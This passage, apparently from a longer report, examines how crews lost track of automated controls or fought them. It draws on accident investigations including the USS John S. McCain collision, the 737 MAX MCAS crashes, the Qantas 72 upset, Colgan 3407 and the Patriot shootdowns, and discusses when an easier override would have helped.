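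The guarantee covers only a driver who behaves like the 13-state machine, which approximates a simulated driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to correct the machine whenever the strategy fails against the full simulated driver, but had not yet done so. In a published extract from one run, two of the three entries for ordinary driving show the car applying a different acceleration from the one the driver chose, although the strategy should pass that choice through. The log may record the two values at different moments.

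This analysis also reverses Degani and Heymann's approach by checking whether the car can cope with the driver. None of the 13 states represents what the driver believes about the car's three modes. A driver who does not realise that the car has started braking could still be confused, even if the car never hits anything. Checking for that confusion would require a second model, of the car as the driver understands it.

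Making the simulated human more lifelike may not be enough. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares models of human behaviour used to train robots for highway driving and handing over objects. No measure of realism consistently identified the models that produced the better-performing robots. The experiments concerned training, so they do not show that realism is a poor guide for safety checks, but they are a reason to test a human model on the task it will be used for.

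The state-machine method has a more basic problem when the machine has learned its behaviour from data. A neural network that turns camera images into steering may have only one mode that the driver can see, "engaged", and can surprise the driver without leaving it. An analyst can still check the conventional logic around the network, such as the rules for engaging it, requesting a takeover or handing back control, but there may be no useful list of transitions to compare within the engaged mode.

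*MILE* (2025) represents the operator's expectations without discrete modes, which suits such machines better. A neural network estimates what the person thinks the robot will do, and it learns this from when and how people intervene. But the method is meant for training the robot, and a network fitted to past interventions cannot rule out surprises in situations nobody has met yet.

*IDDMBSE* (2026) combines several kinds of check for autonomous systems, on the grounds that model checking relies on simplifications that quickly lose fidelity and testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults. Its third component is a monitor that checks the running system for breaches of its safety requirements. It can catch behaviour the designers did not foresee, but only once the vehicle is moving, when whoever has to respond may have only a few seconds.

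## Accident investigations: crews who lost track of the controls or fought them

When a machine does something its designers did not foresee, the people on board may have only seconds to respond. Investigators can often reconstruct those seconds from flight recorders, ships' logs, bridge video and survivors' accounts. For example, they can establish which warnings were active and that a pilot pressed a switch three seconds after the aircraft moved. Nobody could safely stage most of these events with real passengers, so accident records are often the only direct evidence of how crews respond.

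Recorders capture what a crew did, so investigators have to infer what the crew believed. Hindsight distorts that inference, because an investigator who knows how a flight ended also knows which of six warnings mattered, and may blame the crew for missing a sign that did not stand out at the time.

Accidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a fault occurs on 1,000 flights, ten of them crash, and in eight of the ten crashes the crew never used a certain switch. Whether this is evidence for the switch depends on how many of the 990 crews that did not crash used it. If 792 of them did not use it either, the proportion is 80 percent in both groups, and there is no sign that the switch helped. Investigators seldom know the figure for the crews that did not crash, because a crew that recovers may file a short report or none. Accident investigations can therefore show that a failure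 is possible and how it unfolds, but not how often crews cope with it.

### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, and 3 minutes and 19 seconds later the ships collided. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. In findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, concluded that the steering had not malfunctioned.

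The crew controlled the ship from touch screens. Two neighbouring stations on the bridge, the helm and the lee helm, could each command the rudders and the two propeller shafts, and the software determined which station's commands counted. Members of the crew were wrong about three things:

| | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | It had failed | The lee helm had control of it |
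| Throttles | They were linked, so both shafts would slow together | Each shaft had a separate throttle |
| Red override button | It sent steering to the station at the stern | It brought steering to the station where someone pressed it |

The captain no longer trusted the navigation system in busy waters, so he had already switched off part of the automation by having the helmsman put the system into a backup manual mode. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the system had issued 63 alerts that month, most about steering and most quickly fixed.

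In the normal mode, two sailors had to confirm any transfer of steering from one station to another. In backup mode, any station could take steering without the other's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain chose backup mode because he wanted more direct control, but this removed the safeguard of two-sailor confirmation. According to Miller and colleagues, neither he nor the Navy clearly understood the danger. The airline trainers' advice to know when to click the automation off assumes that the simpler mode is safer, which was not true here.

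At about 5:19 a.m. the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered the lee helmsman to take over the speed. A third sailor began the transfer from a menu on the helm's screen and had transferred control of the port shaft when, at 5:20:39, steering went to the lee helm too. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains that the helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current. The rudders returned to zero, and the ship began to turn left whatever he did with the wheel. Both screens showed which station was in control, but in a small box with green lettering not much larger than 12-point type.

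The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering by accident. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the third sailor all denied touching a control that could have done this, so the finding depends heavily on digital logs.

The throttles had come unlinked during the transfer. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that links them, but according to the logs they stayed separate. When an officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. According to the trade magazine Professional Mariner, the port shaft was turning at 44 revolutions per minute and the starboard shaft at 87. The ship swung left by more than 45 degrees in 79 seconds.

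The captain saw that the rudder indicator read zero and could not understand why the ship was turning. He and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had caused so many alarms before, and nobody was checking the throttles. Rankin and colleagues' sensemaking model fits this case well, because a steering fault was a familiar frame that seemed to explain the turn.

The bridge had an effective override, a red button at the helm. The NTSB found that if the crew had pressed it when steering seemed to fail, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision. Professional Mariner reports that nobody on the bridge ever pressed it. Miller and colleagues report that a sailor did, more than two minutes later and too late to help, believing it would pass steering to the stern. Instead, it took steering away from the stern station, which had just gained it. The stern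 station also made things worse because its controls were already set to 33 degrees left when it took over.

It is unclear from the John S McCain accident how much each cause contributed. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen had received at most an hour of instruction, and the lee helmsman had come from a cruiser with a different console. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also finds that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. That other destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident is weak evidence of its safety. The McCain's officers had been complaining about the system since early 2017,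 but the Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no report that mentioned it until 2018.

### What the Navy changed

The Navy first changed its instructions, warning destroyer crews that they could transfer control by accident or lose track of which station had it. It later required captains to certify that their crews could make transfers correctly. It also told every captain using the system to assign steering and speed control to different sailors. The McCain's captain had ordered this division of control without preparing his crew for it. He later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

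The Navy then decided to restore physical throttles, the most common request in its survey of crews, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). The crews' preference doesn't prove that levers reduce mistakes, but levers do address one of the McCain's problems. A Navy spokeswoman explains in Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* that anyone on the bridge can see at once if two levers are in different positions, and that a mechanical lock can hold them together. The levers would not have prevented the steering transfer that started the confusion.

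The retrofit has been slow. The Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020 and expected to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. In May 2023 the crew of the USS Fitzgerald were training on equipment that their ship would not receive until the following year, according to DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*. The Navy is also replacing the steering software, partly to reduce the differences between ships. Ell (2025), in *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*, describes the first destroyer crew to train on the new version, which the Navy had developed for aircraft carriers. Until the whole fleet has it, destroyers will have several kinds of console, and sailors who move between ships may still have to relearn the controls.

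### How MCAS worked

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, the automation repeatedly undid what the pilots had done, whereas the McCain's rudders and engines responded to whichever station had control. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

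Both aircraft had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings that tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic:

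1. MCAS becomes active when the pilot is flying by hand, the flaps are fully retracted and one angle-of-attack sensor reads above a threshold.
2. It trims the aircraft nose-down. On the accident flights the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
3. When the reading falls below the threshold, MCAS returns the stabiliser to its original position.
4. The pilot can stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on the control wheel.
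5. If the reading is still high five seconds after the pilot stops trimming, MCAS trims nose-down again.

The logic makes sense if the sensor reading is true. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, MCAS never returns the stabiliser, and every correction by the pilot starts another five-second wait. Small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections can also add up. Suppose trim moves equally fast in both directions, and the pilot trims up for only eight seconds each time MCAS trims down for ten. After five rounds, the aircraft is as far out of trim as if the pilot had left one whole MCAS movement uncorrected.

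Barshi and colleagues point out that pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. Pilots could stop it permanently with two cutout switches on the central console, which disconnected the trim motor. But those switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

### Three crews with the same fault

A false sensor reading triggered MCAS on three flights. The Lion Air aircraft also had the fault on its previous flight, when a different crew landed it safely.

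| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20 degrees too high | About 20 degrees too high | 59 degrees too high |
| Electric trim by the pilots | Countered several movements | Countered more than 20, the last few only partly | Countered the first partly and the second fully |
| Cutout switches | Used, briefly reversed, then used again | No recorded use | Used, then apparently reversed |
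| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

On the earlier Lion Air flight, the pilots corrected several movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cutout and then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. Although he did not know the cause, he now knew enough to cut the motor off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, according to Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019.

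After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. According to the Indonesian investigators, he did not report the constant stall warning or the use of the cutout switches. The next crew therefore had no warning that the aircraft might trim itself nose-down. The recovery is well documented mainly because the earlier flight was still on the recorder when the aircraft crashed the next day.

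The crew of flight 610 also stopped MCAS, perhaps without knowing it, by extending the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out. When the crew retracted them, it started again and moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots kept correcting it until near the end of the flight.

Nine days after that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to move the switches to the cutout position and leave them there. It also noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting off the motor. The Ethiopian crew therefore had information the Lion Air crews had lacked. They discussed the switches and used them after the second MCAS movement, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level.

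The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser trimmed nose-down. The first officer tried the hand wheel and said it was not working. The aircraft was flying very fast, and the force of the air on the stabiliser at high speed can make the wheel extremely difficult to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two short nose-up movements from the pilots' electric trim, which could only have worked if someone had reconnected the motor. The crew presumably wanted the electric trim back, but reconnecting it also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and the aircraft dived.

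### What Boeing had assumed

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might run when it should not. It rated that hazard "major" in normal flight, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating matters because it determines how demanding the safety requirements are for the equipment, the procedures and the training. It relied on several assumptions about pilots, which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance and which Boeing used for all its models:

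- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the column, for example by retrimming.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they had memorised, which includes the cutout switches.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, because it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

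On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's speed and altitude displays differed from the first officer's, which triggered two more alerts, and the Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert. Most of this began at or just after take-off, before MCAS moved anything, so the crews were already dealing with what looked like a speed or stall problem. The movement MCAS caused was also intermittent, while the failure Boeing expected pilots to recognise was continuous.

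The assumptions were partly right. The pilots of flight 610 retrimmed repeatedly, which kept them flying for several minutes, but it did not lead them to use the cutout switches. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It compared the crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

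The NTSB's recommendations went beyond the MAX. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce, develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and require displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already pointed out in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a given design. Three flights are enough to refute an assumption that trained pilots will always respond promptly and correctly, but too few to estimate how likely errors are. Measuring how long pilots usually take to respond requires simulator experiments.

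### The redesign and the dispute about the crews

Airlines and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so the false readings on all three flights would have disabled it. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column alone. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots and changes to the flight manual.

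These changes make the outcome depend much less on a quick diagnosis. A false sensor reading can still confuse the crew by producing a stall warning and conflicting speeds, even if MCAS stays inactive.

Investigators disagreed more about the pilots. When the NTSB issued its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", but stressed that the document did not analyse their actions. The Indonesian final report listed the crew's handling of the aircraft and poor communication between the pilots among nine contributing factors. The others included Boeing's assumptions, the dependence on one sensor, the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals and a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

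Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, focused mainly on MCAS and its repeated nose-down commands. The NTSB agreed that these commands were part of the probable cause, but argued in its published comments that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's performance, including the high speed and incomplete retrimming. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, made a similar criticism. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB concluded that something had struck it, most likely a bird.

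Ethiopia's investigators had a connection to the airline, and the NTSB to the country that built and certified the aircraft, but their accounts of the crew are largely compatible. Better trimming before the cutout might well have saved flight 302, and crews will sometimes fail to perform the right actions in the right order amid false warnings, even when a design depends on it. Investigators can use the flight recorder to determine what the pilots did, but not how much a designer should have expected of them.

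### Movements too brief to override

The pilots of Qantas flight 72 had almost no time to act, whereas the MAX crews had minutes. On 7 October 2008, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply speed, attitude and angle of attack, began to send out false values in short spikes. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, the flight control computers responded to the spikes two minutes later by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

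Unlike the original MCAS, the A330's computers had several sensors to compare and a filter against bad data. When they detected a spike, they ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. A second spike that arrived just as this period ended could get through the filter. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post that quotes the investigators, describes this as the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

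Unlike most accident evidence, that figure includes the uneventful flights. It still can't be used to estimate how often the filter fails when a unit sends spikes, because nearly all those hours involved healthy units. In an interim report, the ATSB identified two other occasions when a unit behaved similarly without upsetting the aircraft. One upset in three known cases is a much more worrying proportion, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

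The autopilot had already disconnected before the dive, so the pilots could not have prevented the injuries by disconnecting it. The flight control computers, which also process the pilot's sidestick movements, commanded the dive. The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, and threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. Airbus redesigned the filter, although the investigators never found out why the unit had sent false data.

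A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark had a similar but smaller upset on 30 October 2025, at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft pitched down without a command and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers, out of 124 people on board, had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's factual record as republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. This time the autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. According to preliminary information in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the upset probably happened as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other. These computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

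On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus told airlines to remove the ELAC's latest software, version L104, from affected A320-family aircraft before their next flight. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (Airbus, 2025) attributes the problem to a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running that version. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move violently enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. No pilot could be expected to override such a movement in time. The remedy was mostly a return to the previous version, L103+, and Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. European and US regulators made the change compulsory.

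Airbus has identified a weakness in the ELAC computer, but investigators have not established that a solar flare triggered it on the JetBlue flight. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026), from the European regulator EASA, kept the ban on L104 and allowed other approved versions as replacements. It describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention solar flares. The NTSB's record applies the same phrase to the software's design and lists the investigation as ongoing.

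Regulators responded differently to the JetBlue incident and the Lion Air crash. After Lion Air, the FAA's first measure was to tell pilots how to respond to MCAS. The system was still unchanged on aircraft in service when the Ethiopian flight took off more than four months later. After JetBlue, airlines removed the suspect software within days of the alert, so pilots did not have to recognise or correct anything. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier decision, because Airbus could go back to an older version with a long service record, while Boeing had no earlier MCAS in service on the MAX.

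## Accident investigations: refused commands, mistaken overrides and unused vetoes

The computers on the Qantas and JetBlue flights moved the aircraft without a command. On two other Airbus flights, the pilots gave a reasonable command and the computers did not carry it out. Software normally blocks a command because engineers decided it was too dangerous in certain conditions, and the sensors indicate those conditions. That decision can be sound and still contribute to an accident if the sensor readings are misleading.

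### Delayed braking at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. An A320 has three means of slowing down on a runway. Ground spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct air from the engines forwards, and the wheels have brakes. The official Polish report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, gives the conditions for each:

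| Device | Condition before it would work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear struts compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels on both main gears turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main gears turning at more than 80 percent of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer |

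The conditions on spoilers and reversers exist because deploying either in the air is dangerous. Spoilers that open a few metres up can drop the aircraft onto the runway. In 1991 a reverser deployed without a command on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The condition on the brakes prevents the aircraft from landing on locked wheels if the pilot is already pressing the pedals.

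A firm, level landing on a dry runway meets all these conditions almost at once. At Warsaw, the crew's precautions against the weather helped prevent this. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted and was now partly behind them, at 18 knots against a limit of 10. The extra speed kept the wings generating lift, so little weight reached the struts, and the bank of about three degrees put only the right main gear on the ground. According to a separate summary by the University of Bielefeld, the tyres slid on a film of water and did not spin up to the required speed.

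The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway at a ground speed of 170 knots. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which did not work, and asked his colleague for help. Four seconds after touchdown the reverser levers were fully back, also without effect. The spoilers opened and the reversers started to move only when the left gear took weight, nine seconds after the right. The brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on, killing one of the pilots and a passenger.

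During those nine seconds the aircraft used up 755 metres of a 2,800-metre runway. A rough calculation suggests how much this mattered. After the left gear touched, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of 1.92 metres per second squared. With the same deceleration from the moment the right gear touched, when its speed was 87.5 metres per second, it would have needed:

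stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 87.5² / (2 × 1.92) ≈ 1,990 metres

The aircraft had 2,030 metres of runway left at that point. The estimate is too crude to prove that the aircraft would have stopped on the runway, but the aircraft would at least have been moving much more slowly when it reached the end.

The Polish investigators stated that the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. The wheel brakes could be bypassed with a switch that turned off the anti-skid system, but the pilots would have had to realise within seconds that wheel speed was the problem. Braking without anti-skid on a flooded runway could also easily have locked the wheels.

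The investigators judged that the crew could also still have abandoned the landing. They gave the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, and the design of the braking logic as a factor that affected those decisions. But the pilots believed that both main gears had touched down, so they had reason to expect the brakes to work at any moment. They probably could not tell from the cockpit whether the delay was about to end or would last nine seconds.

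### Stall protection at Bilbao

Iberia flight 1456, an A320 with 143 people on board, was landing at Bilbao in gusty wind on the night of 7 February 2001. Just before touchdown, a pilot normally raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. Both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, but the nose did not come up. The aircraft hit the runway while descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, according to *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the report by Spain's accident investigator, CIAIAC. The nose gear collapsed and the aircraft was damaged beyond economic repair. Twenty-five people were injured, one seriously, probably all during the evacuation.

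The flight control computers had activated the stall protection, the A320's hard limit on the angle of attack. With the flaps fully extended, the protection was meant to start at 12 degrees and to allow no more than 15. The true angle never exceeded 10 degrees, but the software used a forecast:

anticipated angle = actual angle + rate of increase × f

The factor f was zero when the pilots held the stick less than 5 degrees back and rose to 1 at 10 degrees. Airbus had added the forecast so that the protection would start sooner if a pilot manoeuvred very aggressively. At Bilbao, an upward gust increased the angle of attack by 3 or 4 degrees per second just as both pilots were pulling. An A320 adds the two sidestick movements together, and the total soon passed 10 degrees. An actual angle of attack of nearly 10 degrees could therefore produce an anticipated angle of 13 or 14, enough to trigger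 the protection.

From then on, pulling the stick could only command an angle of attack within the range the protection allowed. The software could also lower the nose if the airspeed was falling, to damp long swings in speed and height. CIAIAC thinks a tailwind gust that reduced the airspeed may have triggered this response just before impact.

The pilots could have switched the protection off by pushing the stick forwards, for example by half a degree for half a second. But they were about five seconds from the runway and sinking fast, with a "sink rate" warning sounding. A pilot would be unlikely to push the nose down then. The captain selected full power for a go-around below 50 feet, too late for the idling engines to respond.

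Airbus removed the forecast from the A320's software and made the protection easier to cancel below 200 feet. Until the new version was ready, crews landing in gusty conditions had to use less flap and more speed, and to go around at once if the "sink rate" warning sounded below 200 feet. FlightGlobal reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified the protection. CIAIAC also mentions a landing in Canada in 1999 in which the same protection had prevented a gentle flare, so there had been some warning of the problem.

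When this kind of protection works as intended, the result may be a minor incident. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on its approach to Paris in 2012 without the crew noticing. The protection activated, and the aircraft was not damaged. A collection of accidents will therefore overrepresent wrong refusals relative to correct ones.

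### Pulling against the stick pusher

The captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 overrode a protection that was working correctly. On the night of 12 February 2009, his Bombardier Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. The crew had reduced power and lowered the landing gear, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude as the aircraft slowed. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a developing problem by compensating for it. In this case, the speed display showed the problem. A red and black band rose towards the current speed for 18 seconds, but neither pilot responded.

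The stick shaker then activated and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft had not yet stalled. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions that made the warning come earlier, and the NTSB found that the aircraft still had enough speed for them to correct the situation. The captain needed to lower the nose and apply full power. Instead, he pulled back on the control column within a second, and the aircraft stalled.

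About seven seconds after the warning, a stick pusher moved the control column forwards to lower the nose. A stick pusher is a soft limit, and on the Q400 a pilot could overpower it with a pull of 80 pounds and then hold it off with 66. It activated three times, and the captain pulled back after each activation, with forces of 41, 90 and 160 pounds. About 20 seconds after the pusher first moved, the aircraft crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person in the house.

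The NTSB thought the aircraft might have recovered in time if the captain had let the pusher lower the nose and had responded properly. But the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, a case study of the crash, says recovery was impossible once he had pulled the column fully back. The first officer had also retracted the flaps without being asked, which raised the speed needed to keep flying.

The voice recorder gives no clear sign of what the captain believed. He and the first officer had seen a training video about a different kind of stall, caused by ice on the tail, in which the pilot should pull back. The NTSB attributed his actions to startle and confusion. It thought he was unlikely to have been deliberately responding to a tail stall, because the symptoms did not match and he had never practised the recovery. It also could not establish whether anyone had ever shown him the stick pusher working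 on a Q400.

After the crash, another Colgan crew had an unexpected stick-shaker warning while approaching Burlington, Vermont, at night. That captain pushed forwards, applied full power and landed safely. She had been flying by hand, so she did not also have to deal with an autopilot disconnecting. Her recovery shows that the warning could prompt the right response, but one success and one failure are little evidence of how often it would.

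The Lion Air pilots also pulled back against an automatic nose-down command while the stick shaker was vibrating. They were right to do so because their aircraft, unlike the Colgan aircraft, was not stalled. A pilot therefore could not determine whether to resist from the shaker and the nose-down movement alone, and would have had to compare the airspeed, pitch and engine power.

### An isolated brake at Wootton Bassett

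At Wootton Bassett in England, the crew of a steam train cancelled an automatic brake application that seemed pointless, which also disabled a protection they soon needed. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), by Britain's rail accident investigator, RAIB, describes two safety systems on the 1947 locomotive. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn before some speed restrictions and before any signal that requires the driver to slow or stop, and applies the brakes if the driver does not press a button within 2.7 seconds. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes if the train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

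On 7 March 2015 the driver of a steam train was leaning out of the side window because steam and smoke blocked his view ahead. The cab was noisy, and he took 4.1 seconds to acknowledge a warning about a temporary speed restriction. The brakes came on. The train was doing 59 mph and the restriction was 85 mph, so there was no danger. The driver knew that the rules still required him to stop and call the signaller, but he also knew that a steam train takes a long time to get moving again and would probably delay other trains. He indicated to the fireman that the brakes had come on, and the fireman opened a valve that released them.

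This took about 12 seconds, during which the horn sounded again. The second warning was for a yellow signal, which meant the next signal was red. The driver acknowledged it in half a second, thinking it was part of the first warning, and did not see the yellow signal. A wrongly placed speed-restriction board may have added to his confusion.

The valve was still open as the train approached the red signal. About 350 metres before the signal, TPWS detected the train travelling at 53 mph, above the 45 mph limit for triggering the brakes. It sent a brake demand, which the open valve blocked. Neither man had fully understood that the valve disabled TPWS as well as AWS. The driver saw the red signal too late, and the train stopped across a junction, 550 metres beyond the signal. The rail regulator, ORR (2016), puts the distance at almost 700 metres. Another passenger train had cleared the junction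 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal, and nobody was hurt.

RAIB calculated that a working TPWS would have stopped the train about 420 metres past the signal, short of the line the other train had used. The open valve therefore removed the protection against a collision. The override had also contributed to the driver's mistake, because he missed the yellow signal while his attention was inside the cab, mainly on getting the brakes released.

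The crew's decision looks worse when judged by the rule for overriding. Overriding a brake demand could have killed people if the demand was necessary, and would only have avoided some delay if it was not. The driver could be nearly certain that the speed restriction was harmless, but the valve also cancelled every later demand, and he could not know whether those would be necessary.

RAIB concluded that using the valve to bypass the brakes had almost certainly become accepted practice among some crews on the locomotive. Witnesses' estimates of how often this happened ranged from nearly every journey to two or three times in several years. Recordings survived for only three earlier days of main-line running, and crews had done so on two of them. A plastic seal should have revealed any use of the valve, but most crew members had never seen one fitted. The operating company did not routinely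 check the recordings, and the channel that monitored the valve had been broken for at least ten months. ORR prosecuted the company, finding that it lacked adequate procedures, training and monitoring to prevent deliberate misuse.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies approaching objects and can launch missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

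The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators saw a missile symbol approaching their position. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The British board of inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide. They fired, in accordance with their rules for self-defence.

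The board found several reasons why the operators did not recognise the mistake. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the identification modes. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had little information about wider air traffic. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing, but from what the crew could see, waiting put their own lives at risk.

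The F/A-18 was shot down on 2 April after a Patriot system mistook it for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre writes that the launchers were on standby, which prevented them from firing, until an officer ordered them to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were available. In this account, the crew removed a veto without realising it, rather than failing to use one, which is a form of mode confusion.

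The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot batteries faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. Even if the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false tracks alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew trained to expect massed missile attacks would have little reason to suspect that a warning was false.

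The operators' authority to stop an engagement could protect an aircraft only if they had reason to doubt its classification. Most of what they knew came from the system that had made the error, so they had no conflicting information to act on.

### When an easier override would have helped

| Case | What the operator knew | Time available | Was the machine right? | Likely effect of an easier override |
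|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | The aircraft was on the runway and had to slow down | 9 seconds before spoilers and reversers began to work | No | A slower overrun, or none |
| Bilbao | The nose had to come up | About 5 seconds | No | A softer landing, with some risk of a stall |
| Colgan 3407 | Apparently not that the aircraft was stalling | About 20 seconds after the pusher first activated | Yes | An even weaker protection |
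| Wootton Bassett | The speed restriction was harmless, but not that a red signal lay ahead | About 12 seconds to release the brakes | Yes about the red signal | More frequent bypassing |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Not that the target was friendly | About 1 minute | No | Probably none |

How well operators decided depended more on whether they knew something the machine's sensors had missed than on how much time they had. The pilots at Warsaw and Bilbao had the least time and chose a sensible action, while the Patriot crew had the most and fired on an ally. An easier override would probably have helped at Warsaw and Bilbao because the pilots were already trying to do the right thing. Unlike some driverless cars that will not move, an aircraft running out of runway also cannot wait for help.

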